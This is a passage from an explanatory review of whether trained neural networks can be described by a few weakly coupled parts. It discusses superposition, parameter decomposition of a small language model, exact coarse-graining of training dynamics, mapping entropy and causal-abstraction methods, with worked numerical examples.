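*Mixture-of-experts* models have more explicit divisions. Some of their layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could help keep computations separate, since most experts are inactive for any given token. Lee and colleagues note that such designs encourage specialisation but provide no criterion for judging whether the experts are meaningful parts. Neither group tested experts. The architecture gives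 little reason to expect weak coupling, because the experts add their results to the same list of numbers for each token, and later layers can read all of it.

### Coupling and time-scales together

None of these studies measures both coupling and time-scales, which a test of Ando and Simon's theorems would require. The eigenvalues in Filan and colleagues' work describe a random walk that can move back and forth between layers, while a signal in their networks passes through each layer once. The experiments on circuits and classes compare final outputs, so they can't show whether differences inside a part fade before they affect anything outside it.

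A suitable experiment would set the activations of one group of units in two ways that give the same total, then measure, step by step, how fast the difference inside the group shrinks and how much of it reaches other groups. Looped language models are good candidates because they apply the same rule at every step. If the difference disappeared inside the group before much of it had spread, the total would be a valid summary of the group.

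## Can a network have a clean high-level description without weak coupling?

A short description of a network leaves out most of its internal details, so it works only if those details don't affect the variables it keeps. In Simon's building, the details stop mattering because heat evens out inside a room before much of it leaks away. In a trained network, they could be irrelevant for other reasons. For example, most of the network's mechanisms may be inactive on any given input, or many of its neurons may be interchangeable.

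### Mechanisms that share neurons

A network can represent more features of its input than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent five features as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, numbered in order. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.31 and replaces a negative result with zero. If only feature 1 is active, its reading is 0.69 and the other four are zero. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in the direction of feature 2. The reading is then positive for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two features that are present.

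Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. It also rules out weakly coupled blocks of neurons, because in this example each neuron helps represent all five features.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for separate parts in the weights instead. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of lists of the same length, the *parameter components*. A good decomposition meets three criteria:

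- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component spans few layers, and its matrices have low rank. (A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output.)

For example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue may involve neurons in several layers. One component could still contain all of that knowledge, and deleting the component should change nothing when the input is unrelated to the sky.

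Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the components that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. Braun and colleagues tested it on three kinds of toy network with known mechanisms. The first was a superposition network like the one above, where each component ended up with the weights for one feature. The second computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. In both, the method found a component for each function, up to a small error.

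The method was impractical for large networks because every component was as big as the network. It was also sensitive to the number of components kept per input, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the components with *subcomponents*, rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance for the current input, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises high importance. An unimportant subcomponent must therefore be removable wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones. This version recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer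 Models* (2025) extended the approach to transformers.

Random removal temporarily substitutes for weak coupling. On a given input, the important subcomponents have to produce the right output whatever the strength of the idle ones. This test is stricter than the one in the circuit searches Drori criticised, which held the rest of the network in one artificial state. But the set of idle subcomponents changes with the input, so there is no permanent boundary between them and the important ones.

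Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their training removes subcomponents at random and also searches for the removals that do the most damage. The resulting decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average token needs 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicts text when only parts of the decomposition are active. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

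| Active parts | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability of the right next token falls by about a fifth. Removals chosen to be harmful do much more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such removals, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to these removals would not be desirable, but the figures mean that the "unimportant" subcomponents are unimportant only under ordinary conditions.

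There is good evidence that the subcomponents are more than a convenient way to write the weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. They also used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the expected results. However, the subcomponents do not follow the divisions of the architecture. In one layer, a single pair directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads, and removing the pair's contribution destroys that attention in all of them.

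The decomposition gives a short description of what the network does on each token, but not of the network as a whole. Each subcomponent consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the 205 that a token needs hold 1 to 3 per cent as many numbers as there are weights outside the vocabulary tables (28 million). All 10,000 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights they replace. An online announcement, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. That is optimistic, given how much accuracy the four-layer model loses when only its important parts are active.

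### Interchangeable neurons

If many units respond to the rest of a system in the same way, a few totals may be enough to predict their combined behavior. In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is exactly true of training, treating gradient descent as a continuous process instead of a series of separate steps.

Their simplest example has two weights, a and w, and an output u = aw that should become 2. With a = w = 1, the output is 1 and rises at a rate of 2. With a = 2 and w = ½, the output is also 1 but rises at a rate of 4.25. The output alone therefore can't predict its own future. What is missing is how strongly a given error moves the output, which Wang and colleagues call the *learning operator*. Here it is K = a² + w², and the two quantities together obey

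u′ = −K(u − 2) and K′ = −4u(u − 2).

This is an exact law, but it saves nothing, since it replaces two weights with two other variables.

A set of summary quantities has an exact law of its own if and only if any two settings of the weights that give the quantities the same values also give them the same rates of change. This general condition is the counterpart of lumpability for smooth nonlinear systems.

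Their main example is a network with one input x, one output and m hidden neurons. Neuron i has an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight a. It contributes a(wx + b)/m to the output when wx + b is positive, and nothing otherwise. Put neurons in the same group if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. Within a group, every neuron then learns according to

a′ = pw + qb, w′ = pa, b′ = qa,

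where p and q depend only on the network's current errors and are the same for the whole group. The product aw, for instance, changes at the rate

(aw)′ = a′w + aw′ = p(a² + w²) + q(wb).

Because p and q are the same for every neuron in the group, the average of aw changes at a rate that depends only on the averages of a² + w² and wb. Repeating the calculation for each new average gives five per group: the averages of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b². Their rates of change depend only on one another and on the errors. These averages also determine the outputs on the training inputs, and therefore the errors, so the law requires no other variables.

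Wang and colleagues tested this on a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, trained on three inputs. The neurons formed three groups, so 15 averages could replace the 720 parameters. The outputs predicted from these averages differed from the full calculation by only about 10⁻¹³, while a standard approximation that keeps the learning operator fixed became steadily less accurate. The argument does not require weak coupling between groups. Whenever two groups are on for the same input, each affects the error that trains the other. The averages suffice because every neuron in a group receives the same p and q.

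The law is the same for any number of neurons, m, and only the starting averages vary with the random initial weights. Across widths from 60 to 1,920 neurons, the resulting differences in the output shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m, as the theory predicts.

The law holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any training input, which was true throughout the short test run. It reduces the number of variables only when there are few groups. With 1,000 training inputs, each of the 240 neurons could be in its own group, and five averages per group would make 1,200 variables, more than the original 720. The averages also predict the outputs only for the training inputs. Each neuron can bend the graph of the output at its own place and by its own amount, so an exact description of the whole graph generally needs at least two variables per neuron, or 480 in this network. Wang and colleagues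 claim no general five-average law for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which the four-layer language model above uses.

Another way to exploit redundancy is to keep a few of the neurons themselves. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose which ones to keep by a measure called *mapping entropy*. They record only whether each hidden neuron's activation is positive or negative, and count how often each pattern of signs occurs in the data. Discarding some neurons merges the patterns that differ only in those neurons. The method then splits the total frequency of each merged group evenly among its members and compares the result with the original frequencies:

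S = Σ p log(p / p̄), summed over all patterns,

where p is a pattern's original frequency and p̄ the reconstructed one.

Suppose two neurons produce the patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− with frequencies of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent. Keeping only the first neuron merges the first two patterns and the last two. Splitting their totals of 80 and 20 per cent evenly restores the original frequencies, so the mapping entropy is zero. Keeping only the second neuron gives every pattern 25 per cent and a mapping entropy of 0.19. The method therefore keeps the first neuron. But suppose the network's task is to sort inputs into two equally common classes, and the second neuron is positive for exactly one of them. The method would then discard the neuron that identifies the class. A description with low mapping entropy can therefore preserve the pattern frequencies but lose the network's function.

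In practice the two often go together. Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens at varying positions in the image. When their method kept between 3 and 12 neurons, the reduced network was usually much more accurate than most networks that kept the same number of neurons at random. The advantage disappeared when the method kept more neurons. They did not compare the method with pruning rules that use the correct answers, or test how the reduced networks respond to interventions.

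Another of their experiments shows that interchangeability is fragile. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons to imitate a network with two. If the ten had been exact copies of the two, the method would have kept one copy of each. After training they were only near copies, and the method had to keep four neurons before it represented both originals equally. When 25 neurons imitated five, it had to keep 15.

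### Searching for the right variables

A researcher can also start with a hypothesis about what a network computes and search for variables that fit it. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm is to check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Earlier experiments found no separate sets of neurons that carried the two intermediate results. But they did find separate sets of variables that carried them after rotating a layer's activations, which replaces the neurons with an equal number of weighted sums of neurons.

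To test such a rotation, one runs the network on two inputs and copies the sums that supposedly carry the algorithm's first result from one run into the other. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output will match what the algorithm gives when its first result is copied in the same way. The share of tests that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and a training procedure adjusts the rotation to raise it. This verifies a causal abstraction directly, without requiring the neurons or the rotated variables to form weakly coupled blocks.

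A sufficiently flexible map might make any hypothesis fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen if the map need only be invertible. Their theorem assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. Any algorithm for the task then counts as an abstraction of the network. Roughly, because the activations identify the input, the map itself can carry out the algorithm and then select activations that lead to the required output.

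Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem, because they also used networks that could not solve the task. They tested a simple algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", using Pythia language models of several sizes. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted even models with random weights almost perfectly. With rotations, the fit was close to perfect only after full training, and it improved roughly in step with the model's own ability. On the task with pairs of objects, nonlinear maps reached over 80 per cent for untrained networks. But one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, so a map that exists in theory may be hard to find.

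The obvious reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Geiger and colleagues note that these have been enough for many tasks, and knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. But there is an example in small recurrent networks, so a ban on nonlinear maps could hide real structure. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into something that looks like the variable a researcher wants to find. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, by contrast, failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility.

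Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, because a researcher can use any such map to control the network. But they argue that not every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation, in their view, should also predict what happens with inputs that weren't used to fit the map. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, the same algorithm should predict how the child judges pairs of arrows. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this test, since a nonlinear map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another.

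This is the better reply, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how networks encode information. But the evidence for a description is then only as good as the range of new cases that researchers try. A successful map may also leave unclear where in the detailed model each high-level variable lies. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not settle this. Settling it requires a separate assignment of low-level variables to high-level ones.

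Simon's aggregates largely avoid both problems because the walls determine the blocks and the analyst chooses average temperature as the aggregate variable before testing any prediction.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A network can have a clean high-level description without being nearly decomposable. The 15 averages predict the training of a 720-parameter network exactly, although its groups of neurons can affect one another strongly. After an intervention that changes the weights without switching any neuron on or off for a training input, the recalculated averages predict the outputs from then on. The Hopfield network described earlier is a second example, though its description covers the network in use, not its training. Both networks have an exact symmetry or a special formula for their weights. The evidence for ordinary trained networks is weaker, because it rests on learned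 maps for small tasks and on parameter decompositions that lose accuracy.

Weak coupling is not sufficient either. Imagine a network of two unconnected halves, each of which has memorised arbitrary labels for a million images. The coupling strength is zero, so the network is completely decomposable. But no description with far fewer variables can predict the labels, because they follow no pattern. Weak coupling limits how much information about its neighbours is needed to predict a block, but it does not limit how complicated the block itself is. In Ando and Simon's theorem, fast settling simplifies the block. Without it, even very weak coupling may not be enough, as in Yu and colleagues' slow-settling chain.
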